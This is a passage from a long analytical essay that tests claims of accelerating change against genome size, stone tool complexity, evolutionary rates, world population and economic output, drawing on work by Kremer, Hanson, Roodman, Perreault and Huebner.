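The variety of plant forms also grew in episodes, according to *Evolution of phenotypic disparity in the plant kingdom*, which notes that many important new features appeared long after the genes involved in building them. The red alga showed a similar delay between the genetic information and the change it made possible.

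Kurzweil could reply that size stopped mattering once evolution had shifted from body plans to brains. That may be true, but then no single measurement can show the acceleration. Someone has to decide which trait matters at each stage, and the lists have the same problem.

### An exponential through five genomes

Genome size looks like a better test of Kurzweil's theory, because DNA is his main example of an information backbone. Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, argue that the genetic complexity of organisms has grown exponentially, doubling about every 376 million years. They measure complexity by the length of functional, non-repeated DNA rather than total length, because some single-celled organisms have far more DNA than humans do.

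The five data points come from an earlier paper by one of the pair, *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life* (Sharov, 2006). The last column of this table is calculated from Sharov's figures, with the eukaryotes placed at 2.05 billion years ago and the mammals at the present.

| Group | Years ago | Functional DNA, base pairs | Doubling time since the previous group |
|---|---|---|---|
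| Prokaryotes (bacteria and similar cells) | 3.5 billion | 0.5 million | – |
| Eukaryotes | 1.8 to 2.3 billion | 2.9 million | 570 million years |
| Worms | 1 billion | 73 million | 230 million years |
| Fish | 500 million | 133 million | 570 million years |
| Mammals | Recent | 480 million | 270 million years |

An exponential curve, which is a straight line on a semi-log plot, fits these points with an R² of 0.97. But the doubling time falls, rises and falls again, so the points show neither a steady rate nor a steady acceleration. Even if the exponential is right, it counts against the hyperbola that Korotayev fitted to the milestones.

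Sharov and Gordon think that genome growth may have been slightly faster than exponential. They calculate doubling times of 1,080 million years for archaea and 756 million for bacteria, both longer than for eukaryotes. But archaea and bacteria are still alive, so the comparison shows that some lineages grow more slowly than others, not that growth sped up over time. For humans, they add brains, language, books and computers and arrive at a doubling time of about 20 years, which is therefore not a measure of genome growth.

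The choice of points drew the most criticism. Pigliucci (2013), in *Moore's law and the origin of life*, repeats the biologist PZ Myers's charge that the points were cherry-picked and that plants and fungi would disrupt the trend. Sharov had explained in 2006 that he left plants out partly because their genomes contain many repeats and partly to follow the "best performing groups". The functional genome of thale cress, a small flowering plant, is about a third the size of a mammal's, although by Sharov's dates flowering plants and mammals appeared at the same time.

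Following the record-holders is a reasonable method, which Payne and colleagues also used for body size, but Sharov did not apply it throughout. For worms, fish and mammals he used a typical genome from a leading group, but for prokaryotes and eukaryotes he used the smallest known genomes, which belong mostly to parasites that may have lost genes. He reasoned that most living microbes have gained DNA since their group began, so the smallest genomes should be closest to the ancestor's. This is plausible, but no one has an ancestral genome to check it against, and a low starting point makes later growth look faster.

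The journal published its reviewers' reports with the 2006 paper. Eugene Koonin objected that all life was prokaryotic for the first 1.5 to 2 billion years, yet the graph has one point for prokaryotes. He saw no evidence that their largest genomes grew then or later, and proposed an early burst, a long standstill and another burst when eukaryotes arose. Chris Adami called the paper an example of "how not to analyze data". He said his own marathon times also fell along a straight line, but he would not use that line to predict when he would break the speed of sound. Sharov replied that he had offered supporting evidence, not proof.

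Sharov and Gordon extend their line back to a single base pair and conclude that life began 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion. Since Earth is only about 4.5 billion years old, they infer that life arrived from space, and Panov defended his own curve the same way. Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2014), in *Earth before life*, showed that the data do not require this. Errors in the dates flatten the fitted line, which makes the estimated origin too early. When they assumed a typical dating error of 500 million years and corrected for it, the 95 percent prediction interval just reached 4.5 billion years ago. The corrected line itself still put the origin at about 8.5 billion years ago, so the five uncertain points can't settle when life began.

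### Steps in making a stone tool

Stone tools provide the longest measured record of human technology. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to find when people began to rely on techniques too complex for one person to invent alone. According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), they measured a tool's complexity by counting the steps, or procedural units, needed to make it. To estimate what is possible without know-how passed down from others, they also counted the steps in tools used by chimpanzees and other primates, in the work of inexperienced human toolmakers, and in stones flaked at random.

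Their sample contains 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites in Africa, Eurasia, Greenland, Oceania and the Americas. A summary posted by arclein (2024) gives the number of steps:

| Years ago | Steps in a sequence |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million to 1.8 million | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | Up to 7 |
| Since about 600,000 | Up to 18 |

For a million and a half years, toolmaking barely became more complex. The maximum number of steps rose by three over the next 1.2 million years, and by eleven in the last 600,000. If it had kept growing at the middle period's percentage rate, it would have reached only about nine by now. Growth clearly sped up, but three broad periods can't show whether it followed a smooth curve or jumped once.

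The sample also averages only one sequence per 53,000 years. A maximum tends to rise with the number of sequences examined, so if most of the sites are young, the latest maximum is likely to be higher for that reason alone. But other evidence supports a change around 600,000 years ago. According to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, experiments in which modern people learn to make ancient tools suggest that late Acheulian techniques are very hard to learn by watching. These techniques appeared in the Middle Pleistocene (roughly 750,000 to 125,000 years ago), which also has consistent traces of controlled fire and of wooden structures built from logs that people cut with hafted tools.

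By counting steps, Paige and Perreault measured complexity directly, though only for stone tools. *Complexity and technological evolution* argues that studies often cited for the growing complexity of technology did not measure complexity. One counted outstanding contributions to academic fields, and another traced how new machines developed from old ones.

The long flat stretch is a problem for the idea that preserving what works is enough to speed up innovation. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap among dated African sites of the Oldowan, the early stone-tool tradition, long enough to suggest that toolmaking had died out there. If they are right, people passed the knowledge on for more than a million years without adding much to it, rather than repeatedly losing the skill and starting again. One explanation, from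 Lewis and Laland's simulations, is that copying can be accurate enough to preserve simple techniques but too inaccurate for complex ones to accumulate.

### Why short spans give fast rates

Many claims about acceleration rest on rates, such as the percentage change per year in a bone or a spear point. Rates from different periods are hard to compare because a rate depends on the length of the interval over which it was measured.

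In a 1983 paper in *Science*, the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich compared rates of change in the form of animals and found that they fell steadily as the time span of measurement lengthened. The following year the journal printed an exchange between him and Stephen Jay Gould, under a title that called the smooth curve "a psychological and mathematical artifact". In *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates*, Harmon, Pennell and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in every kind of evolutionary rate, including changes in DNA, changes in traits and the formation of new species, with the highest rates always measured over the shortest spans.

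Reversals are one cause. Suppose wet and dry years alternate, and a bird's beak grows by 0.5 mm in each wet year and shrinks by the same amount in each dry one. The beak changes by 0.5 mm a year when measured annually, but shows no net change over ten years. If wet and dry years instead occur at random, the net change typically grows with the square root of time. Over 100 years it is about ten times the yearly change, so the measured rate is about a tenth of the yearly rate.

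Measurement error has a similar effect, even when a trait changes at a steady pace. Suppose a type of spear point gets longer by 0.001 mm a year, and errors in measuring the samples add 1 mm to the measured difference in length between any two dates.

| Time span | True change | Measured change | Apparent rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.001 mm | 1.001 mm | 1.001 mm |
| 100 years | 0.1 mm | 1.1 mm | 0.011 mm |
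| 10,000 years | 10 mm | 11 mm | 0.0011 mm |
| 100,000 years | 100 mm | 101 mm | 0.00101 mm |

The true rate is the same in every row, but the apparent rate is about a thousand times higher over one year than over 100,000 years. An error in the other direction would not cancel this out, because these studies ignore the direction of change. In the first row, such an error would give an apparent rate of 0.999 mm a year.

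O’Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, over short time scales, turned this reasoning into a model:

rate = h/t + mt + b.

Here t is the time span, b is a constant rate, mt allows the true rate to change steadily as the span gets longer, and h/t is the contribution of error, which forms a hyperbola when plotted against t. In the spear-point example, h is 1 mm, m is zero and b is 0.001 mm a year.

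They fitted the model to five published sets of rates, including Gingerich's, and found that the error term dominated at short time spans in all of them. They then split each rate into an amount of change and a time span, shuffled the amounts at random, and recalculated the rates, so a water flea's change over one summer might be divided by the 98 million years between two dinosaurs. In the largest set, with 5,886 rates of change in body size, the model explained 86.9 percent of the variation when fitted to the real data. When fitted to shuffled data, it still explained an average of 85.6 percent of the variation in the real data. Nearly all of the apparent pattern therefore remains after shuffling removes the link between change and time.

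The artefact doesn't account for everything. At long spans the real data differ from the shuffled data, and for DNA changes the shuffled fits were substantially worse. Evolution can also be fast over short periods for biological reasons. According to *How fast is fisheries-induced evolution*, a population responds rapidly to selection at first and then more slowly as it uses up its genetic variation. But a biologist who measured dinosaurs every year would have found fast rates too, so a fast rate over a short span doesn't show that evolution has sped up since then.

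The time span over which a rate is measured usually depends on the date. Records of the last few centuries allow comparisons over a year or a decade, while fossils may be separated by millions of years. Because shorter spans tend to give higher rates, a plot of rates against age will tend to rise toward the present even if nothing has sped up. Milestone charts are an extreme case of this, because each milestone counts as one unit of change however long the interval before the next.

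O'Meara and Beaulieu recommend comparing equal spans of time. Tree-ring researchers often do this by measuring growth over a similar number of years in old and young wood. A study of recent bird extinctions used moving 100-year windows and, contrary to expectation, did not find the highest rate at the present. It would also make sense to use equal spans when testing any claim that technology is moving faster than ever.

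### Culture against biology

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, had to deal with this artefact when he asked whether culture really changes faster than biology. He collected 573 rates of change from archaeological studies, covering traits such as the length of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and the diameter of clay pipe stems, and compared them with 503 rates for the bodies of animals. He expressed both in darwins, a unit defined by

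rate = |ln x₂ − ln x₁|/Δt,

where x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes at the two dates and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. At one darwin, a trait grows or shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 in a million years.

The simple average rate of change was 4,709 darwins for the artefacts and 3,187 for the animals. However, these averages mix very different time spans, and Perreault found that cultural rates, like biological ones, are lower when measured over longer spans. He therefore plotted the logarithm of each rate against the logarithm of its span, fitted a separate line to each group, and compared the lines at equal spans. His model also allowed for some studies contributing many more rates than others.

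| Time span | Typical change in animals | Typical change in artefacts | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 1 year | 1.5% | 2.2% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% | 5.7 |

Cultural change is therefore faster than biological change, and the gap widens over longer time spans, but the measured rates of both fall as the span grows. On Perreault's fitted lines, a span a thousand times as long brings only about 16 times as much change in artefacts, measured on a logarithmic scale, and about 4 times as much in animals. A random walk would bring about 32 times as much. Most year-to-year change in both groups evidently cancels out or runs into limits.

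Perreault also found that older artefacts changed more slowly, with the typical rate falling by about 44 percent for each tenfold increase in age. He attributes this at least partly to the longer time spans between older finds. He analysed the effects of age and time span separately, so his results don't show whether any acceleration toward the present remains after correcting for time span.

He acknowledges that his sample has limits. Because a sudden change in style can look like the arrival of a new people, he used only places where the population appeared to be continuous, so he may have missed the fastest cultural changes. The dimensions of pots and arrowheads are also weak evidence about institutions or computers, and they can't capture one kind of tool replacing another, as the gun replaced the bow. Such replacements are closer to what milestone lists record.

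For these traits at least, the comparison supports the modest claim that culture gave our ancestors a way to change that was several times faster over a millennium than the evolution of their bodies. But a switch from a slower process to a faster one produces a one-time jump in the rate of change, and a smooth acceleration would require culture itself to keep speeding up.

### What the ground preserves

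Old material is also scarcer than young material, because erosion, decay and later building have had longer to destroy it. Suppose people left 100 campsites every thousand years, and a tenth of the surviving sites disappeared in each later millennium. Archaeologists would find about 12 sites from 20,000 years ago for every 100 from the present. Constant activity would look like exactly exponential growth, with an eightfold increase over 20,000 years.

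Another bias in the fossil record tends to make counts of how many genera existed at once rise toward the present. A genus that is alive today counts as present in every period since its first known fossil, even if it left no fossils in between. An extinct genus counts only up to its last known fossil, so its recorded history is often too short. Korotayev, Markov and Grinin argue in *Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History* that biodiversity grew hyperbolically because richer communities gave rise to further diversity. This feedback may be real, but these biases also make the counts rise, so a good fit to the raw counts would be weak evidence for it.

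Uneven preservation can even produce the time-scaling pattern. In the fossil record of marine animals from the last 539 million years, short-lived groups appear to gain and lose species faster than long-lived ones. Reijenga and Close showed in *Apparent timescaling of fossil diversification rates is caused by sampling bias* that incomplete sampling of lineages can explain the difference.

Gaps in the record can also make gradual change look abrupt. *Game-Changing Innovations* warns that if only a few sites survive, a slow improvement in toolmaking may look like a jump between one site and the next. The rise in stone-tool complexity is open to this problem, and the plateau before it may hide advances in wood and hide, which decay readily. Gaps matter less for body size. Payne and colleagues argue that moderate sampling errors would shift maximum body size by no more than one or two powers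 of ten, while each burst raised it by about six. Fossil burrows and tracks also grew larger from the Ediacaran to the Ordovician, so the later burst doesn't merely reflect better preservation of large bodies.

Most of these biases make the recent past look faster or richer than it was, so a record that shows no acceleration despite them is strong evidence against a single law of acceleration that covers everything. Body size is such a record, with a billion-year plateau and slow growth since the Ordovician. Stone tools became complex faster after 600,000 years ago, but only after a very long period of little change, and the biases tend to exaggerate the late rise. The evidence that culture changes faster than biology is stronger, because Perreault compared the two over equal spans of time.

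## Population and economic output

World population avoids one difficulty of the fossil and tool records, because the unit being counted, a person, is the same in every period. Historians have estimated it back to a million years ago, although the oldest figures are little more than guesses. The estimates show growth speeding up. Economists have an explanation that assumes only that a larger population has more ideas, and it doesn't depend on better ways of storing information.

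### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined two older ideas in a simple model. One is that more people means more potential inventors. Two farmers can't use the same plough at once, but any number of them can use the idea of a plough, so an invention costs no more when more people benefit from it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast:

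growth rate of technology = gN,

where N is the population and g is research productivity per person.

The other idea comes from Thomas Malthus. Better technology produces more food, and the population grows until income per person is back near subsistence. Because land is limited, each extra worker adds less than the one before. If land accounts for a share s of output, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 1/s percent more people, or 3 percent if the share is a third. Putting the two ideas together gives

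growth rate of population = gN/s, so dN/dt = (g/s)N².

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth. Each doubling of the population takes half as long as the one before, even though individuals are no more inventive and their records are no better.

Independent evidence supports the Malthusian half. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) compared countries before industrialisation and found that better land and technology led to denser populations, but not much richer ones.

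### The doomsday curve

The most famous population hyperbola is older than Kremer's model. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, three researchers in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, published it in *Science*. They reasoned that animals in a crowded population compete with each other, which slows growth, whereas people can communicate and work together against nature. Human growth might therefore speed up with numbers. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

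N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The typical error was about 7 percent. The predicted population becomes infinite in 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes the date was a joke. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

The group also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If so, the predicted date did not stay a few decades ahead of each observer, as it would with a milestone list shaped by its author's viewpoint. But the calculation relied on modern estimates of the population during those reigns. The curve also fails when extended backwards, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago.

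Later writers often round the exponent to 1, which makes the curve an exact hyperbola. Bellina and colleagues, for example, use a constant of about 215,000 when population is in millions. With a singularity date of 2027, this gives N = 215,000/(2027 − t). The two versions differ more than the rounding suggests:

| Year | Rounded formula, billions | 1960 formula, billions | Actual population, billions |
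|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 30.7 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

The United Nations' 2024 revision put the population that year at about 8.2 billion.

Some accounts of when the prediction failed conflict because they use different formulas. The population stayed ahead of the 1960 formula for decades. A 1987 note in *Science* by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that the population was still ahead in 1994. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* dates the departure from the prediction to around 2000.

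The growth rate had stopped following the curve well before that. On a hyperbola, the growth rate is one divided by the number of years left, so it has to keep rising. This table compares the average rate that the rounded formula requires with the rate in Kremer's data:

| Decade | Required growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970s | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980s | 2.4% | 1.8% |

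David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Population kept rising quickly for a while because the rate was still high, but from the early 1970s, staying on the curve would have required an acceleration that did not occur.

Population growth could not have kept accelerating for much longer in any case. By 2007 the rounded formula required the population to double within ten years, and by 2020 within three and a half. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would need radical changes in human fertility.

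Fertility fell from about 5 births per woman in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s. Kremer explains the change by dropping the assumption that population responds instantly to technology. Population can grow only so fast, so income per person rises once technology improves faster than that. Richer parents tend to have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and they invest more in each child's education. Better technology then stops increasing the population, although a larger population may still produce more ideas. This account fits the slowdown better than famine or exhausted land would, but Kremer devised it after the slowdown had begun.

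### What Kremer tested

Kremer's data run from one million BC to 1990. He used the historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for 10,000 BC to 1900, estimates by the biologist Edward Deevey for three earlier dates, and mainly United Nations figures for the twentieth century. He compared the population at the start of each of 37 periods with its growth rate during that period.

In Kremer's data, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more population growth per year. Population explained 92 percent of the variation in growth rates, or 62 percent when he gave longer periods more weight. He also estimated the power of population to which the growth rate is proportional. This power would be 0 for exponential growth and 1 for exactly hyperbolic growth, and his estimates ranged from 0.9 to 1.4.

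Random errors in the early figures should weaken the positive relationship between population and growth. If a historian underestimates the population in one century, growth into the next will look too fast, so a low population will seem to go with high growth. A more serious problem would arise if a historian filled gaps by assuming steady acceleration, because that could create the relationship. Kremer replies that McEvedy and Jones, if anything, believed that populations advanced suddenly and then levelled off.

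His other test doesn't need a growth rate for every century. Around 10,000 BC, the melting ice caps raised the sea level and cut several regions off from each other. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have pulled ahead by the time Columbus restored contact. Kremer set his model to match the Old World's population density in 1500 and calculated what it implied elsewhere:

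| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by design) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 | – |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and spear-throwers. Tasmanians had neither of those tools and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. If size made no difference, there would be a 1 in 24 chance of the four regions that still had people falling in this order.

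This is good evidence that population size matters, because the seas separated the groups and the comparison doesn't depend on a choice of milestones. It is weaker evidence for hyperbolic growth, because many models in which more people have more ideas would predict the same order, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate. The model's estimate for the Americas is only about a sixth of the actual density. To match the Old World, Kremer also needed population to boost growth about six times as strongly as it does in his own century-by-century data. He suggests that errors in the early estimates and differences in land may explain part of the mismatch.

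### One curve or a few steps

After about 1800, population is a poor guide to the pace of innovation, because much of the gain from innovation went into higher incomes instead of more people. Total economic output reflects both. Korotayev, in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development*, reports that output grew even more steeply than population until the 1970s, roughly in proportion to 1/(t* − t)².

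Plots of economic output can look as regular as Kurzweil's chart of milestones. The popular Slate Star Codex essay *1960* plots the world economy's doubling time against years before 2020, and the points fall along a nearly straight line. Such plots make large errors look small, for the same reasons the milestone charts do.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, proposed a different history. He used estimates of world output by the economist Brad DeLong (1998), with newer population figures for prehistory, and fitted a sequence of growth modes. Each mode is a long period of exponential growth, which ends when a faster kind of economy overtakes it. In the version that Hanson prefers, from his May 2000 revision, the modes are:

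| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

To let transitions be sudden or gradual, he combined an old economy x and a new economy y using the formula

output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

If a is 1, this is a simple sum. A larger value makes the switch sharper, and a value near 0 makes it very slow. Hanson's best fit is 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. He suggests that farming replaced hunting because the two competed for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other.

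By these values, the growth rate took about 2,400 years to go from a tenth to nine tenths of the way between the hunting and farming rates. That is less than three doublings at the farming rate, so the transition was sharp by the standards of the time. The same part of the industrial transition lasts about 430 years, from roughly 1800 to 2230, which makes it hard for people living through it to tell it from a smooth acceleration.

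Hanson's curve misses the data by 1.7 percent on average, against 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which becomes infinite in 2004. But his curve has eight parameters and an ordinary hyperbola has at most three, so his should fit more closely. The industrial mode is also doubtful. By his curve, growth around 2020 should have been halfway between the farming and industrial rates, at about 5.5 percent a year, which doubles output in under 13 years. By Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. DeLong's series includes extra growth since 1800 to allow for better and more varied goods, but this explains less than half of the gap.

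Hanson calculated that if another mode followed with a speed-up similar to earlier ones, the economy would double every one to three weeks. He also estimated when the new mode would begin by assuming that output grows as much during the industrial mode as it did during hunting or farming. This gave dates of 1976 and 1996, both already past when he revised the paper.

### A hyperbola with accidents

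The smooth reading has a more careful statistical form in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. A plain hyperbola has no room for the Black Death or the fall of Rome, or for the way a setback delays everything that comes after it. Roodman therefore adds random shocks at every moment. Leaving out the technical details, his model is

growth rate of output = s·yᴮ + δ + random shock,

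where y is output, s measures how strongly output feeds back into growth, and δ allows for losses such as forgotten knowledge. The exponent B decides the kind of growth. If B is 0, the underlying growth is exponential. If it is 1, growth is proportional to output, as in Kremer's simple model for population. Any value above 0 can send output to infinity at a finite date.

For output since 10,000 BC, Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Ignoring shocks and losses, this means each doubling takes about a third less time than the one before. Starting from output in 2019, the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman doesn't believe the literal prediction. He points out that new inventions take time to spread, and that any such delay rules out infinite output. In a version of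 the model where growth uses up natural resources, the explosion turned into a collapse.

Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the histories that the model generates. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Roodman had fitted the model to the same history. In a harder test, he fitted the model only to earlier data and then forecast the next observation. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts. The observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the earlier surge. Since 1990 four observations in a row have been low. Roodman concludes that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model expects.

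Steady growth in the United States is an older problem for smooth acceleration. Output per person there has grown by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration. Roodman replies that economic theory explains this poorly. In standard models where inventions, workers and machines can all increase with output, growth tends to speed up or die away. Economists get a constant rate only by assuming that something grows steadily for reasons outside the model. Roodman may be right about the theory, but two centuries of steady growth in a leading economy are better documented than the economy of 5000 BC.

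### How much the early figures can bear

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the data from before the Industrial Revolution are too poor to favour hyperbolic growth. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in an earlier book by McEvedy and Jones, who acknowledged that they sometimes guessed at numbers.

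Using several datasets doesn't help much if they share a source. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for all his population estimates before 1500. DeLong based his early output figures on Kremer's population series, and Hanson based his on DeLong's.

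Small errors can make an acceleration disappear. Kremer's table has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. Suppose the true figure for the year 1 was half as large again, which is well within the 75 percent margin of error that Roodman takes from a historical database:

| Population in the year 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BC to year 1 | Doubling time, year 1 to 1500 |
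|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
| 255 million | 1,670 years | 2,030 years |

Growth speeds up with the first figure and slows down with the second. Roodman checked whether data errors affected his result. When he lowered or raised all the early output figures together, B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62 and the explosion date between 2043 and 2050. But that check moves neighbouring figures in the same direction, so it is a weak test of how an error in a single century would affect the result.

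Garfinkel also looked at archaeological estimates of population and found that the better-grounded ones are weak evidence against hyperbolic growth. He concludes that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well. He favours a less tidy alternative than Hanson's, in which growth in each era is irregular and stays below some rough upper limit.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that he accepted much of the criticism of the data but not the conclusion. The lack of reliable figures for the years 1 to 1500 removes one piece of support for the smooth reading without supporting the stepwise one. Christiano also argued that three separate exponentials fit the period since 1500 terribly, and that this period has the best data. Roodman, in another comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, objected that Garfinkel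 mostly tests whether B is 1, when any value above 0 gives faster-than-exponential growth. He granted that growth may speed up in episodes, and said that they might all be over.

Both sides accept that growth was far faster after 1800 than before, and that figures for the ancient world are very uncertain. Growth rose gradually after 1500, which counts against an abrupt jump, but the surge from 1820 to 1913 also makes a single unchanging formula less likely. Neither period is evidence of what happened in the ten thousand years before 1500, which a single law would have to cover.

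### Milestones per person

If more people produce more ideas, population growth may explain the recent part of Kurzweil's chart. In *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* (2006), the blogger who later proposed the Special Present fallacy plotted Modis's canonical milestones beside world population for the last two thousand years. The two lines had about the same slope, so the number of milestones per person was roughly constant. If that is right, milestones became more frequent because there were more people to produce them, and each person need not have become more inventive.

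The claim can be checked by dividing each of Modis's intervals by the number of person-years lived in it, using Kremer's population figures:

| Interval between milestones | Length, years | Average population, millions | Milestones per century per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 440 BC to 560 | 997 | 170 | 0.6 |
| 560 to 1461 | 901 | 280 | 0.4 |
| 1461 to 1775 | 314 | 550 | 0.6 |
| 1775 to 1900 | 125 | 1,140 | 0.7 |
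| 1900 to 1950 | 50 | 1,960 | 1.0 |
| 1950 to 1995 | 45 | 3,970 | 0.6 |

The figures are lower than the two per century in the post's title, but the argument depends on the ratio being steady. While the milestone rate rose 22-fold, the ratio stayed between 0.4 and 1.0 and ended at its starting value. The explanation also accounts for the small difference between the last two intervals. Population doubled while the interval barely shrank, so the number of milestones per person fell back.

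If each person contributes equally, the rate of milestones should be proportional to the number of people. This answers the objection that Korotayev's population curve shows a number of people while the milestone curve he compares it with shows a rate.

Further back, the ratio is higher. Modis's milestones at 19,200 and 11,000 years ago are 8,200 years apart, and Kremer's figures imply a population of a little under 4 million for that period. That is about three milestones per century per billion people, five times the later ratio. At the later ratio, a population that small would have taken over 40,000 years to reach the next milestone. The explanation therefore works for roughly the last 2,400 years, which include only six of the 27 intervals on the canonical list. It cannot explain the billions of years before there were people, and the post does not claim that it does.

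Even within those 2,400 years, a constant ratio doesn't prove that population is the cause. Population happened to grow along a near-hyperbola whose asymptote falls in the early twenty-first century. A list-maker writing around 2000 who spaced events evenly on a logarithmic scale would produce a similar hyperbola, so the ratio between the two curves would be roughly constant whether or not population caused the milestones. The isolated regions provide more useful evidence because they support an effect of population on technology without relying on a list of milestones.

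### If the number of people stops rising

Under the smooth reading, milestones keep arriving faster, but under the population explanation they can do so only while the population grows or each person produces more. The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline.

Kremer's paper includes an equation from the economist Charles Jones that shows what a decline might do:

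dA/dt = g·N^ψ·A^φ,

where A is the level of technology. The exponent ψ measures how much more a larger population discovers, and φ measures how existing technology affects further discovery. In Kremer's simple model both are 1, which means that a constant population keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate. For the modern economy he derives values of about 6/5 for ψ and 2/5 for φ. With those values, technology grows by 2 percent a year if population grows by 1 percent. If population stays constant, inventions continue but the percentage growth rate dwindles toward zero.

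A shrinking population has a stronger effect. Suppose technology is growing by 2 percent a year when population begins a permanent decline of 1 percent a year. In Jones's equation, the feedback that produced hyperbolic growth would then work in reverse and lead to stagnation, with technology approaching a ceiling a little over three times its starting level.

These numbers illustrate the equation and are not a forecast. N counts everyone, but only a small share of people do research. Increasing that share could make up for a smaller population for a long time. Machines could also take over some of the inventing. AI Impacts notes that limits set by human fertility might matter less if machine intelligence can substitute for human labour, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion. In either case, growth would no longer depend on how many people are born,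 so the population record could not show how fast growth would be.

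## Counts of inventions and discoveries

The steady number of milestones per person is based on only six intervals, so choosing one different event could change it. A count of thousands of inventions should be much less sensitive to any single choice. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, made such a count and concluded that innovation per person peaked in 1873 and then declined.

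### A peak in 1873

Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre in California, took his events from *The History of Science and Technology* (2004), a reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. He used 7,198 events, dating from the end of the Dark Ages to 2003. He divided the number of events in each year by world population and called the result the rate of innovation.

He reasoned that if technology had no limit, this rate should rise exponentially, because people would have more and more existing technology to build on. If there was a limit, the rate should follow a bell curve that peaks halfway to it. His fitted curve is a bell adjusted for population growth:

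r = 15.11 P^0.3078 × exp(−0.00001732 [P^0.3078 (t − 1832)]²),

where r is the number of events per year per billion people, P is world population in billions and t is the year. With a constant population the curve would peak in 1832, but population growth moves the peak to 1873. The highest single decade in the data is earlier, around 1845.

The rate has fallen steeply since then. Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, gives the latest rate as seven events per year per billion people, the same as in 1600. On the fitted curve, the rate falls below three, the highest level of the Dark Ages, in 2024. Huebner found a similar pattern in US patents, where the number issued each year to US residents, divided by the US population, peaked in 1916.

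Huebner thought the cause was an economic limit. A canal across the United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic, for example, is physically possible but would not be worth the cost. He calculated that technology had reached 85 percent of this limit in 2004 and would reach 95 percent in 2038. But these percentages follow from his choice of a bell curve, which has a finite area under it. Fitting one to any data implies a final total, and the data after the peak can only determine its size.

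### What to divide by

On Huebner's fitted curve, the total number of events per year keeps rising until about 1980, more than a century after the peak per person, because the population was growing. At seven events per billion people a year, a world of six billion produces about 42 events a year. In 1600, with just over half a billion people, the same rate gave about four.

He also considered dividing by average income instead of population. The choice makes a large difference, as his curve and his economic figures show for the twentieth century:

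| Measure | Change from 1900 to 2000 |
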